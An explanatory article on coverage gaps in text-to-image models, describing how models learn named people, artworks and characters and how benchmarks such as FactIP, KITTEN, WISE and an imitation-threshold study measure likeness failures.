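# Why text-to-image models struggle with celebrity likeness, paintings, logos and illustrations, and how coverage gaps are measured

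## What is a coverage gap in an image generator?

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Current models draw landscapes, interiors and anonymous portraits with near-photographic realism. They are less reliable when the prompt names a particular person, painter, brand or character. The picture may be sharp and well composed but show the wrong face, and a viewer who has never seen the person cannot tell.

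*NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of a coverage gap. Four models whose weights anyone can download received the same short prompt, "a picture of the person" followed by a name. For the American actress Casey Wilson, two models of the Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) family produced a face with some likeness to hers, while two Flux models from Black Forest Labs produced a generic face that did not resemble her. The Flux models were newer and larger, with 12 billion parameters against 3.5 billion for SDXL, so neither age nor size explains why they did worse. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and the leading products have improved a good deal since.

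### How a text-to-image model works

Developers train text-to-image models on pairs of images and texts. *Lens* (Microsoft Lens Team, 2026) describes a recent example, a set of about 800 million images that remained after the team removed blurred, watermarked and badly exposed ones. The images came from public, private and synthetic sources, and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that reads both images and text, wrote a caption of about 109 words for each. A model can learn what a name refers to only from such pairs. If the caption for a photograph of Casey Wilson mentions only a smiling woman in a green dress, the pair does not link her face to her name.

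The generator uses three networks. One of them, an autoencoder, compresses each image, because training on raw pixels would take far more computation. Its encoder shrinks the image to a smaller grid of numbers, and its decoder expands that grid back into pixels. *ImageTTS* (2026) reports that FLUX.2-klein, a newer Flux model, reduces every block of 8 by 8 pixels from the 192 numbers needed to store it in colour to 32. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels therefore goes from about 3.1 million numbers to about 524,000.

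A text encoder turns the caption into numbers as well. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that many systems, including Stable Diffusion, take their text encoder from CLIP, an older network that matches images with texts. Lens uses a large language model instead. In both designs, developers keep the text encoder fixed while they train the network that generates the image.

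That network is the denoising network. For each training step the developers take a compressed picture and blend it with random noise:

blend = (1 − t) × picture + t × noise

Here t is a random number between 0 and 1. The network receives the blend, the value of t and the encoded caption, and it predicts the difference between the noise and the picture. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error of that prediction. The Lens team ran 800,000 training steps, each on a large batch of images. Over these steps, the network learns which visible features go with which words.

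The squared error doesn't measure identity, so a wrongly shaped nose on a famous face adds no more to it than a wrongly shaped cloud of the same size. The team then trained Lens further with reinforcement learning, rewarding clean and well-composed pictures. This can make a wrong face more attractive without making it more accurate.

Generation runs the process in reverse. The text encoder processes the user's prompt, and the denoising network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps (20 in Lens). The decoder then expands the result into pixels. The autoencoder's encoder isn't used, since there is no picture to compress. Many systems also use a language model to rewrite a short prompt as a longer description before encoding it.

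Some commercial products don't fit this outline. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation built into the company's general language model, unlike its earlier DALL·E series. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), a "thinking mode" can also use live web search results. A good portrait from such a product may rely partly on a search, so it is weaker evidence of what the model itself has learned.

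The basic process still produces an image when a name is unfamiliar. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2025) found that Midjourney, a popular image service, returns near-identical pictures for unrelated prompts, which they call "default images". For example, a user who enters the Tagalog word "pagpag", a dish made from scavenged leftovers, may get a painting of a woman with a cloud over her face. A pleasant portrait of the wrong woman is much harder to catch than such an obvious error, and Simonen and colleagues suggest that users may accept an attractive default picture and look no further.

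### Embeddings and cosine similarity

To catch such errors in large numbers, evaluators need to compare faces automatically. Most use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to images or text so that similar items lie close together. They usually measure closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists treated as vectors. To compute it, they multiply the vectors entry by entry, add the products, and divide by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result lies between −1 and 1.

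Suppose a face network used only two numbers per face, and a real photograph of an actress, the reference image, had the embedding (3, 4). Its length is 5, the square root of 9 + 16. A generated portrait at (4, 3) also has length 5, so its similarity to the photograph is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 24/25 = 0.96. A second portrait at (4, −3) has the same length but scores (12 − 12) / 25 = 0. By this measure, the first portrait closely matches the photograph and the second doesn't resemble it at all, even if the second is a good image.

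Real face networks use more numbers; the one that Alper and colleagues chose assigns 512 to each face. For each name, they compared four generated images with one reference photograph and averaged the scores. For Casey Wilson, the SDXL models scored above 0.37 and the Flux models below 0.07. Unrelated faces usually score near 0, while two photographs of the same person score well below 1 because age, pose and lighting shift the embedding. So 0.37 suggests a partial likeness, and 0.07 is roughly what a stranger's face would score.

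The automatic score only approximates human judgement. When Alper and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate SDXL's portraits of 100 celebrities, the ratings correlated with the score at 0.56 overall. The correlation was 0.74 for White faces and 0.36 for Asian faces, so a low score is much stronger evidence of a poor likeness for White faces than for Asian ones.

Evaluators can also compare a picture directly with its prompt. CLIPScore is the cosine similarity between the embedding of an image and the embedding of a text. Won, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) use it among their measures in *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment*. It works tolerably for "a dog on a beach" but is a poor test of likeness. Ma, Zhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *LEVI* that neither CLIPScore nor FID, which compares a set of generated images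 with a set of real ones, distinguishes a wrong identity from a legitimate change in appearance.

### What counts as a coverage gap

A coverage gap is a kind of subject that real images contain and users ask for, but that a model cannot reproduce faithfully. Each generation starts from different noise, so a single bad portrait may be due to chance. A coverage gap persists across many attempts and usually across many similar subjects.

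In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) define a related idea, the "conceptual blindspot", as a concept that is present in the training data but absent or misrepresented in a model's pictures. They estimate how strongly a concept figures in generated images (g) and in real ones (r), then compute g / (g + r). A value of 0.5 means the concept is equally strong in both. They call a concept suppressed if its value is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9. In four older models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, bird feeders and DVD discs were suppressed and palm trees were exaggerated.

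A coverage gap differs from this because the subject may never have been in the training data, and because a model can have a gap even when it draws a type of image at the right frequency. For example, a model could draw men in dark suits exactly as often as they appear in real photographs and still get every politician's face wrong.

Poor image quality is one of several failures that are easy to confuse with a coverage gap. *FineGRAIN* (2025) sorts the errors of image models into 27 failure modes, including distorted fingers and limbs. Such errors are separate from likeness, since a portrait with six fingers can still show the right person.

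Failing to follow explicit instructions differs from a coverage gap because the prompt contains everything the model needs. One task from Ma and colleagues, for example, requires a hotel sign with exactly five five-pointed stars. The best of ten model configurations passed 58.69% of their tasks, but the researchers chose the tasks partly for difficulty, so the failure rate is higher than it would be for everyday requests. Knowing a subject well can even make an instruction harder to follow. When Won and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 3.0, a model from 2024, for an Earth in colours other than its own, it kept returning the familiar planet or putting the colour somewhere else. The model had learned the Earth's appearance too firmly for the instruction to change it, so the failure did not come from a gap in coverage.

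A refusal occurs when the provider's rules block or alter a request, regardless of whether the model could draw it. In ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI runs classifiers on the request before generation and checks the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a safety system for the successor model that is built on the same foundations. A tester who counts blocked requests as failed drawings is measuring the company's policy as well as the model's ability.

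### Subjects with a standard outside the prompt

Faces, painters' styles, logos, and illustrated or 3D characters belong together because the user names each one without describing it, so the image has to match a standard outside the prompt. For a prompt like "a red ball," any red ball will do, and a viewer can check the picture against the words alone.

Ma and colleagues define identity fidelity as the probability that a generated picture shows one of the identities the prompt permits. The prompt "a red ball" permits a huge number of identities. A prompt for a sign with a specified word permits only one, and it spells out that word. "Idris Elba" also permits only one, but the prompt gives only his name, so the shape of his face has to come from the model's weights, or from a search or a reference image if the product uses one. Fidelity is different from consistency, since a model that always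 draws the same wrong face has no uncertainty about identity but zero fidelity.

How much a generated image can vary and still be accurate depends on the subject. A logo can vary little in shape, proportion or colour. A face has to remain recognisable through changes of age, expression and light. A cartoon character has a fixed design, but users want it in poses that its designers never drew. A painter's style allows the most variation, because the standard is a whole body of work and a new picture can match it without resembling any single painting. Experts may disagree about whether a picture matches the style. A similarity score therefore means something different for a logo than for a style.

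Chen, Shou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unify-Agent* that image generators struggle with rare subjects mainly because they lack information about what the subjects look like, and that rendering quality is secondary. They tested this on 200 requests for little-known scenes, characters and objects, using an open model called Bagel. Adding background text about the subject to the prompt helped, and supplying two real pictures of it helped considerably more. The same model produced better images once it had the missing information, which supports their view. A longer prompt is only a partial remedy, probably because a few sentences about a face or a mascot leave most of its appearance unspecified.

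### When a faithful picture is unwelcome

A high likeness score is good for some people and bad for others. A parent making a birthday card may want an exact cartoon character. Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) mentions photographs turned into something like "The Simpsons" or a Sesame Street-style Muppet. Its reporter was an enthusiastic user but had heard objections from friends who now compete with systems built partly on creative work used without payment.

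Disney, Universal and Warner Bros accuse Midjourney of infringing their copyrights by training on images of their characters, including Superman, Bart Simpson and Darth Vader, and letting users generate them (Grant, 2026, *Midjourney strikes back*). Midjourney's defence is fair use, the exception in US law that permits some unlicensed copying. The case was still open in August 2026, when the studios asked the court to reject Midjourney's attempt to narrow it, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. If Midjourney drew a perfect Darth Vader in a coverage test, the image would count as a success, but the studios could also use it as evidence.

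Alper and colleagues built their test largely for people who want to know whether a model can reproduce their face, and who are relieved when it can't. Coverage scores are best read as descriptions of what a model can do. They don't measure whether it should, which providers decide differently for different subjects.

### Three causes that can look the same

A model may return the wrong face for a name because it never learned what the person looks like. This happens when the person's pictures are missing from the training data or the captions do not connect them with the name. Alper and colleagues call the result "identity fabrication", in which the model makes up a plausible face from what the name suggests about sex, ethnicity or age.

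Another possibility is that the model learned a distorted version of the subject. Its pictures then resemble the subject somewhat, but they exaggerate some features and lose others. For example, a request for a painter's style may produce the painter's most famous motif whatever the scene. A third possibility is that the provider blocks the subject. In 2025, GPT-4o could imitate the styles of some artists when a prompt named them, but OpenAI added a refusal for living artists. Strictly, this is not a coverage gap in the model, but a user who receives a vague substitute instead of an error message cannot tell the difference.

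The remedy depends on the cause. More or better-captioned pictures could help with a subject that the model never learned, but not when the cause is a rule. The generated pictures can help identify the cause. Alper and colleagues compared real names with similar invented ones, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. A model's four pictures for a name tend to look alike if it has learned the face, and to vary if the name is unfamiliar. If it has learned a distorted version, the pictures might resemble one another but not the reference photograph. However, some models draw such similar faces for every name that similarity alone is weak evidence that they have learned a face.

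Alper and colleagues generated the Flux portraits of Casey Wilson by running the downloaded weights on their own hardware, so no filter in an online service can have altered the request. That leaves something in the training as the explanation. They could report only informal speculation among users that machine-written captions had replaced the original ones, or that somebody had deliberately removed personal names. Either change would have left her photographs in the training data without linking them to her name, and nobody can tell from the generated portraits alone which happened.

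## Which subjects do current models get wrong, and by how much?

In March 2026 Chen and colleagues tested more than two dozen image models on FactIP, a benchmark of prompts about rarer people, characters, objects and places. Google's Nano Banana 2 scored 88.5 out of 100, ByteDance's Seedream 5 scored 87.3 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 scored 69.9. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download, FLUX.2-dev from Black Forest Labs scored 56.3 and its 2024 predecessor, FLUX.1-dev, scored 28.9. The coverage gap was fairly small in the best commercial products but still wide in open-weight models.

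### How FactIP works

Annotators searched the web for subjects that appear less often than the most popular ones, and the team removed any that were too common to be a challenge. The full benchmark has 2,462 prompts in 12 categories. About 1,500 ask for characters, broadly defined to include celebrities, mascots, mythological figures and subjects from animation, games and comics. Another 615 ask for objects, meaning food, artworks, toys, and famous individual animals or plants. The remaining 347 ask for landmarks and festivals. Each prompt comes with two real reference images.

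Most prompts put the subject in a scene. In one example from the paper, the poet William Butler Yeats, wearing pince-nez glasses, pauses over a manuscript in his stone cottage study. The prompt does not describe his face.

A judge model, which is a vision-language model that scores images in place of a human, compares each picture with the prompt and the two references. It gives four marks from 0 to 10. Clarity is for sharpness and detail, content for following the prompt, and aesthetics for composition, light and colour. Relevance is for identity. The judge's instructions list traits such as face, hairstyle, costume and colours, and tell it to ignore pose, background and anything that also differs between the two references. The overall score weights the marks as follows:

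overall = 10 × (0.05 × clarity + 0.10 × content + 0.10 × aesthetics + 0.75 × relevance)

A picture that gets zero for relevance and full marks for everything else would score 25, so FLUX.1-dev's average of 28.9 is not far above what a very good model could get without drawing any subject correctly. The scores are average ratings, so 88.5 does not mean that 88.5% of the pictures showed the right subject.

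### Sharp pictures of the wrong subject

FLUX.1-dev's pictures of characters were clear but usually showed the wrong thing. On a scale of 0 to 100, they averaged 92.5 for clarity and 17.0 for relevance. On the same prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 94.4 for clarity and 62.6 for relevance, and FLUX.2-dev scored 92.4 and 46.6. Because the three models' clarity scores are so close, a user who judged them by image quality would miss almost all of the difference between them.

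An early version of SDXL scored 38.2 on celebrities, compared with 36.1 for FLUX.1-dev, even though SDXL's pictures of characters were less sharp. The margin is small, but it fits Alper and colleagues' finding that the newer Flux models drew Casey Wilson's face less accurately than the SDXL models did.

More recent open-weight models do much better than either. FLUX.2-dev, Qwen-Image, Z-Image, HunyuanImage 3.0 and Emu3.5 all scored between 53 and 58, about twice FLUX.1-dev's score. Their similar scores suggest that the remaining gap isn't specific to one developer.

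The paper gives the same four marks for the Seedream and Nano Banana models, but those rows appear to be in a different order from the column headings. This doesn't affect their overall scores.

### The hardest categories

The overall scores by category show that artworks and toys were the hardest subjects for several models:

| Category | Nano Banana 2 | Seedream 5 | GPT-Image-1.5 | FLUX.2-dev | FLUX.1-dev |
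|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity | 92.5 | 87.5 | 77.7 | 54.2 | 36.1 |
| Animation | 82.6 | 85.0 | 64.0 | 52.9 | 21.4 |
| Game | 89.0 | 89.5 | 64.1 | 55.8 | 28.1 |
| Comic | 83.7 | 86.8 | 61.9 | 52.2 | 31.9 |
| Mascot | 89.1 | 90.9 | 69.4 | 62.9 | 22.6 |
| Mythology | 95.2 | 87.8 | 93.0 | 90.4 | 57.7 |
| Art | 86.9 | 77.5 | 42.8 | 33.7 | 15.8 |
| Toy | 94.8 | 89.5 | 48.9 | 38.6 | 20.9 |
| Food | 94.8 | 96.0 | 92.1 | 74.0 | 18.0 |
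| Animal or plant | 88.1 | 81.5 | 88.1 | 75.3 | 50.9 |
| Landmark | 88.3 | 88.8 | 76.0 | 61.9 | 23.2 |
| Festival | 96.4 | 82.8 | 95.4 | 81.9 | 58.8 |

GPT-Image-1.5 scored 92.1 on food but only 42.8 on art and 48.9 on toys. One likely reason is that a picture of dumplings can vary widely and still be correct, while a picture of a collectible figure has to match a specific design. The art category covers individual works such as paintings, calligraphy and national treasures. It does not test whether a model can make a new picture in a painter's style, so the art score is weak evidence of how well the model imitates styles.

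All five models scored higher on celebrities than on subjects from animation or comics. The difference was 14 to 16 points for GPT-Image-1.5 and slight for FLUX.2-dev. The celebrities included scientists, politicians, executives and athletes as well as entertainers, and the team had removed the most common subjects. The result may therefore not hold for film stars and world-famous cartoon characters.

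Small differences in the table may not be meaningful because the samples are small. Chen and colleagues calculated all of their reported scores from a subset of 500 prompts with the same mix of categories as the full set. That subset has about 26 prompts for art, 25 for toys, 16 for mascots, and 10 each for mythology, festivals, and animals or plants. A difference of a few points on mascots could easily be due to chance, but the 44-point gap between Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image-1.5 on art is very unlikely to be.

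### What else could affect the ranking

Web search, as well as training, may contribute to Nano Banana 2's score of 88.5 and to the differences between products. The paper does not report whether any commercial system looked up its subjects while generating. The effect could be large, since the paper's own search-based system, Unify-Agent, scored 73.2, while its base model, Bagel, scored 50.9.

Refusals may also have affected the scores. Chen and colleagues do not report how many requests the providers blocked or altered, or how such cases were scored. Rules on copyrighted characters might explain part of GPT-Image-1.5's weaker results on animation and comics, but they are less likely to explain the low scores on national treasures.

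The judge, Seed2.0, might also favour Seedream, since ByteDance makes both. The two may, for example, have learned from similar images. Google's model still came first, so any such bias was not enough to put Seedream first, but it could have widened Seedream 5's 17-point lead over GPT-Image-1.5.

The prompt's language also matters, because the instructions for writing prompts require Chinese for Chinese subjects and English for all others. A model that handles Chinese poorly may fail a prompt even if it has learned the subject. FLUX.1-dev scored low on following the prompt, at 51.9 for characters and 40.4 for objects, so it often missed parts of the requested scene as well as the subject. Its score of 18.0 on food, a category with many regional dishes, may be partly due to the language of the prompts. The paper doesn't give separate scores for the two languages, so the size of the effect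 is unknown.

The main contrast remains despite these problems. GPT-Image-1.5, FLUX.2-dev and FLUX.1-dev have almost equal clarity scores but very different relevance scores, and a judge's taste alone seems unlikely to produce that pattern. The order of the top two models is much less certain, because they are only 1.2 points apart.

### KITTEN: human ratings of specialised subjects

Older benchmarks are a partial check on FactIP because they use different subjects and judges. *KITTEN* (2024), from Google DeepMind and the University of California, Merced, covers 322 subjects from Wikipedia in eight domains: aircraft, vehicles, cuisine, flowers, insects, landmarks, plants and sports. It includes no people, fictional characters, artworks or logos. Its 6,440 prompts include requests for a plain photograph of an Italian palace and for the same palace made of crystal.

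Five people compared each image with real photographs of the subject and scored its faithfulness from 1 (no similarity) to 5 (completely faithful). Google's Imagen 3, the best of the four ordinary text-to-image models, averaged 3.17. It scored 4.26 on cuisine and 4.04 on vehicles, but only 2.31 on landmarks, 1.98 on plants and 1.63 on insects. The low insect scores mean the model could draw a convincing insect of the wrong species.

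Flux scored higher overall than the older Stable Diffusion model, 2.74 against 2.51, but it scored lower on insects, landmarks and plants, which are rarer subjects.

Scores also varied with the type of prompt. Imagen 3 scored 4.08 when the prompt asked for a plain photograph of the subject, 2.79 when it asked for an artistic style such as an oil painting, and 2.78 when it added other objects. A test that uses only plain photographs would overstate how well a model handles the same subject in an illustration or a scene with other objects.

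In the newest KITTEN results, Chen and colleagues gave Bagel 2.64 out of 5 for likeness to the subject, using GPT-4o as the judge. They list this score beside scores for older models that match those in the original KITTEN paper, which used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Small differences between the old and new scores may therefore reflect the different judges. The comparison includes none of the leading commercial models from 2026.

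### T2I-FactualBench: the cost of being specific

*T2I-FactualBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2024) covers a larger set of about 1,600 subjects. Most are animals, plants, places and everyday objects, but 132 are people, including Taylor Swift and Barack Obama, and some are branded goods, such as a Chanel handbag. The benchmark has no category for fictional characters, artworks or logos. GPT-4o compares each generated picture with a reference image, checking the shape, colour, texture and details separately.

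For prompts that asked only for an image of one subject, Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 46.2 out of 100 and FLUX.1-dev scored 35.6. DALL-E 3 scored 55.5, but on a different set of subjects. Huang and colleagues left people out of its test because OpenAI's policy restricted images of them.

In the most informative experiment, the team took 100 prompts that combine several subjects and replaced each specific name with a general one, such as "dog" for "Basset hound dog". FLUX.1-dev's score for drawing the subjects correctly rose from 55.3 to 84.3, and Stable Diffusion 3.5's rose from 65.0 to 85.3. The scenes were otherwise the same, so a general inability to compose complicated pictures cannot explain the difference. Part of the rise is automatic, because a dog of any breed satisfies the general prompt.

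Huang and colleagues also noticed that scores rose as tasks became more complex. Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 46.2 on single subjects and 68.9 on combinations of subjects. They attribute this to the language model that wrote the harder prompts, which tended to choose better-known subjects because those are easier to combine sensibly. If they are right, the fame of the subjects can affect a benchmark score more than the difficulty of the task does. Two benchmarks with a category for people may then give very different results if one uses pop stars and the other immunologists.

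Bagel scored 31.8 on the single-subject prompts in the March 2026 results from Chen and colleagues. Neither these results nor KITTEN includes scores for the leading commercial models of 2026.

### WISE: working out what the prompt means

*WISE* (Niu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can work out what to draw from an indirect description, although developers often cite it as a test of world knowledge. Most of its 1,000 prompts don't name the thing to be drawn. For example, a model given "Einstein's favourite musical instrument" should draw a violin. The celebrity category also uses indirect prompts. One is for the hat of the main character in the Japanese comic *One Piece*, which a model can draw without drawing anybody's face.

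The judge, GPT-4o, receives the prompt and a written explanation of the right answer, but no reference image, so if the answer is a violin, any convincing violin is accepted. The final score runs from 0 to 1, with 70% of the weight on matching the prompt, 20% on realism and 10% on aesthetics.

When Niu and colleagues rewrote the prompts to state the answer directly, Qwen-Image's score rose from 0.62 to 0.88 and FLUX.1-dev's from 0.50 to 0.73, so much of the original difficulty was in interpreting the clue. DeepGen 1.0 scored highest among the newer open models in their 2026 revision, at 0.73. Chen and colleagues report 0.89 for the first Nano Banana and 0.80 for GPT-Image-1.

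Those two models rank in the opposite order on FactIP, where Nano Banana scores 56.6 and GPT-Image-1 scores 69.3. The contrast is even clearer with Bagel. Letting it reason in text before drawing raised its WISE score from 0.52 to 0.70 but lowered its FactIP score from 50.9 to 47.0. Reasoning can identify the object a prompt describes, such as a violin, but it cannot supply the shape of a face or toy that the model has never learned, so a high WISE score is poor evidence of likeness.

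### HEIM and the first tests of famous people

HEIM, which Lee and colleagues released in 2023, was an early broad evaluation to include named people. It assessed models on 12 aspects, such as image quality, aesthetics and knowledge, and one of its scenarios used prompts for historical figures. *KITTEN* and *T2I-FactualBench* criticise it for covering too few real subjects and for checking mainly whether the picture matched the name in the prompt.

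HEIM used CLIPScore to check whether an image showed the right subject, so a man in a bicorne hat and a French uniform could pass for Napoleon with almost any face. FactIP, KITTEN and T2I-FactualBench instead give the judge real pictures of the subject. The models HEIM tested are also old, so its results are now of historical interest.

### Models released after March 2026

Broad benchmarks include models released since the FactIP results, but they mostly test other abilities. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in May 2026. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 came first, with 65.2 out of 100 on English prompts and 64.7 on Chinese ones. World knowledge is only one of the 23 abilities that make up the score, which also covers skills such as visual storytelling, so a model could gain several points without drawing any named person more accurately.

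*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tested even newer models in October, including GPT-Image-2.5 and Seedream 5.0 Pro. Its 801 prompts are tasks with answers that a program can check, such as drawing 23 dice that add up to 131. It deliberately avoids subjective qualities such as style, and none of its nine categories covers likeness, painters' styles or logos.

Nano Banana Pro led the image models in that test with 23.9 out of 100 under strict scoring, while Nano Banana 2 scored 12.4. But on FactIP, Nano Banana 2 scored 88.5 and Nano Banana Pro scored 66.7. Skill at counting and geometry evidently doesn't predict skill at likeness, so the October results can't replace a new FactIP test of GPT-Image-2.5 or Seedream 5.0 Pro.

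Several kinds of named subject are also missing from the four main benchmarks, whatever the model:

| Subject | FactIP | KITTEN | T2I-FactualBench | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | Yes | No | 132 people | Mostly through clues |
| Fictional characters | Yes | No | No category | Mostly through clues |
| Individual artworks | Yes | No | No category | No category |
| A named painter's style | No category | General styles only | No category | No reference images |
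| Brand logos | No category | No | No category | No category |
| Branded products | Toys | Vehicles and aircraft | Some cars and handbags | No category |

Some of FactIP's mascots belong to companies, but they are characters rather than logos. Many of its toys are 3D figures, but a prompt for a photograph of a vinyl toy doesn't test whether a model can turn a flat cartoon character into a 3D render. Evidence on logos, painters' styles and 3D renders has to come from smaller, specialised studies, and few of the newest models have scores on more than one of them.

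## How many pictures must a model see before it can reproduce a person or a style?

Stable Diffusion models and a close forerunner, all released in 2022, needed roughly 200 to 650 training images of a person or style to reproduce it recognisably, depending on the model and the kind of subject. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2025) calls this number the imitation threshold. The researchers wanted a basis for copyright and privacy claims, since a model trained on only 20 images of an illustrator's work probably did not learn to copy it. The threshold also helps explain coverage gaps, because a user who asks for that illustrator's style will probably not get it.

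The models are old, but their training data come from LAION, a public collection of links to web images with captions. Researchers can therefore count how often a person appears in it, which outsiders cannot do for a model whose developer keeps the data private.

### The ideal experiment and its substitute

The direct way to find the threshold for one actress would be to train many copies of a model that differ only in how many pictures of her are in the training data. The threshold is the smallest number of pictures at which the model draws her recognisably. If more pictures never make the likeness worse, researchers can start in the middle of the range and halve the range with each new model. A range of 100,000 pictures then takes about 17 models, because 2 to the power of 17 is 131,072. Verma and colleagues estimate that this would cost about $10 million for a single actress.

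Instead, they used models that were already trained and many different subjects. In the data for Stable Diffusion 1.1, the singer Samara Joy has 3 pictures, the actor James Garner about 3,300 and Johnny Depp about 90,000. The team compared the likenesses of many such people to look for the number of pictures at which good likenesses begin. They assembled four sets of 400 subjects each, covering celebrities, politicians, classical artists and modern artists. The method gives one threshold for a whole set, so it can estimate a figure for classical artists in general but not for Van Gogh in particular.

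### Counting the pictures

Verma and colleagues first searched the captions for each subject's name. But a caption can name someone who isn't in the picture, as some captions that mention Mary Lee Pfeiffer, Tom Cruise's mother, do. The team therefore collected up to ten reference images of each subject, checked them by hand, and used an embedding network to decide which of the captioned pictures showed the subject. On average, about 60% of the captioned pictures did.

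For the most famous subjects, the researchers checked 100,000 of the pictures whose captions named the subject, then applied the share that showed the subject to the full set. For example, if 500,000 captions named an actor and 60,000 of the 100,000 checked pictures showed him, they would estimate that 300,000 pictures showed him.

The counts are probably too low for less famous subjects. LAION stores links to pictures, and many no longer worked, so the team could retrieve only 74% of the candidates. For subjects with fewer than 100,000 candidates, they counted only the retrieved pictures that passed and did not adjust for the missing ones. If the missing pictures' links still worked when the developers trained the models, a threshold of 399 counted pictures would correspond to about 540 in the training data.

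The count also misses pictures that show a person without naming them. In 100,000 random LAION images, the team's software matched 120 faces to ten very famous people, and only 6 of the captions gave the name. It found Abraham Lincoln 52 times, but only one caption named him, so the count would miss nearly all of those pictures. At that rate, the 2.3 billion images in the data would include more than a million uncounted pictures of Lincoln, compared with the 70,722 in the team's count. Verma and colleagues nevertheless consider the error small, because the 51 missed pictures are only 0.051% of the 100,000 images.

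Some of those pictures may show other bearded men, and a picture without a name teaches a model little about what the name refers to, so leaving such pictures out may be reasonable. But the count also misses captions that call Kate Middleton "the Duchess of Cambridge", which do teach the model something about her.

### Scoring the likeness

The team then generated 1,000 pictures of each subject, 200 for each of five prompts. The prompts asked for close-ups of a person or for works in an artist's style, so that the subject would fill most of the picture. The team compared the results with the training pictures using one embedding network for faces and another for artistic style.

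The imitation score is the average cosine similarity between the generated pictures and the ten training pictures that most resemble them. A model can therefore score well after learning only one version of a face. Samuel L. Jackson's training photographs vary in age, hair and beard, but the generated ones all show a middle-aged, bald man with little or no beard, which still counts as success by this measure. Using only the ten closest matches may also favour famous people slightly, since the ten best among 90,000 photographs will tend to be closer than the ten best among 30.

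Finally, Verma and colleagues sorted the subjects by picture count and ran PELT, a standard algorithm for finding where the average of a sequence changes, on their scores. In essence, PELT tries cutting the sequence at different points and replaces the scores in each piece with their average. It keeps a cut if doing so reduces the squared error enough. The team took the first cut as the imitation threshold.

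### The thresholds

| Model | Image-text pairs in the training data | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model | 400 million | 626 | 449 | 416 | 412 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 2.3 billion | 399 | 284 | 304 | 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.3 billion | 371 | 302 | 302 | 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 5.85 billion | 617 | 385 | 330 | 292 |

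Each figure is an average over 1,000 repetitions, each with a different subset of subjects. The paper gives the celebrity threshold for Stable Diffusion 1.1 as 399 ± 3 in one place and 399 ± 85 in another. These are consistent if 85 is the spread of the 1,000 estimates and 3 is the standard error of their average, since 85 divided by the square root of 1,000 is about 2.7. More repetitions would shrink the 3 without making the threshold any more certain, so 85 is the better measure of uncertainty. The difference between 399 for version 1.1 and 371 for version 1.5 therefore means very little.

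The team's earlier estimates for Stable Diffusion 1.1 were lower, at 364 pictures for celebrities, 234 for politicians and 112 for classical styles. Since one estimate nearly tripled on revision, the thresholds are best read as orders of magnitude. A painter with 10 pictures in the data is almost certainly below the threshold and one with 5,000 is almost certainly above it, but one with 250 could be on either side.

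All four models needed more pictures to reproduce a celebrity than a politician. Verma and colleagues checked subjects with fewer than 1,000 pictures and found that politicians appeared alone in about twice as many pictures as celebrities did. A model can link a name to a face more easily when the picture shows only one face.

They suspect that Stable Diffusion 2.1 has higher thresholds than the 1.x versions because it uses a different text encoder. In support, they show that versions 1.1 to 1.5, which share an encoder, have almost the same threshold for politicians. But those versions also share training data, so the comparison cannot separate the encoder's effect from that of the data. The model trained on the fewest image-text pairs has the highest thresholds and the one trained on the most has the next highest, so thresholds do not consistently rise or fall with the size of the data.

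### Checks against human ratings

Fifteen people rated 100 generated images of 40 celebrities from 1 to 5 for resemblance to real photographs. Half of the celebrities were below the threshold and half above it. The ratings and the imitation scores had a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The team also counted a rating of 3 or more as a successful likeness, and this matched whether the celebrity was above the threshold in 33 of 40 cases (82.5%).

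For styles, one art expert rated five pictures for each of 20 artists. The correlation was 0.91, and the threshold predicted the expert's judgment for 19 of the artists.

These results support the imitation score more strongly than they support the exact thresholds. The celebrities' picture counts range from none to hundreds of thousands, so most are easy cases. A threshold of 250 or 700 might have agreed with the human ratings nearly as well as 399. The style result also depends on one person's judgement.

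### Aliases and group photographs

Some subjects, such as the actress Thandiwe Newton, did not fit the pattern. She had only 172 pictures, well below the celebrity threshold, but scored 0.26, while people with similar counts scored 0.01 and 0.04. For most of her career her name appeared as "Thandie", and Verma and colleagues found another 12,177 pictures under that spelling, for a total of 12,349. The text encoder gives the two spellings nearly the same embedding, with a cosine similarity of 0.96, so the model can use what it learned from one spelling when prompted with the other.

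Most of the celebrities and some of the artists who scored well with seemingly few pictures had more under another name, which explained their scores. The French painter Gustav Adolf Mossa has 19 pictures under his full name and 15,850 under "Mossa" alone. The celebrity chart probably contains other cases, since it lists the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo as "Christiano", with 980 pictures, and the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar under his birth name, Lew Alcindor, with 508. Predicting a coverage gap from a count therefore requires searching for every name that captions might use.

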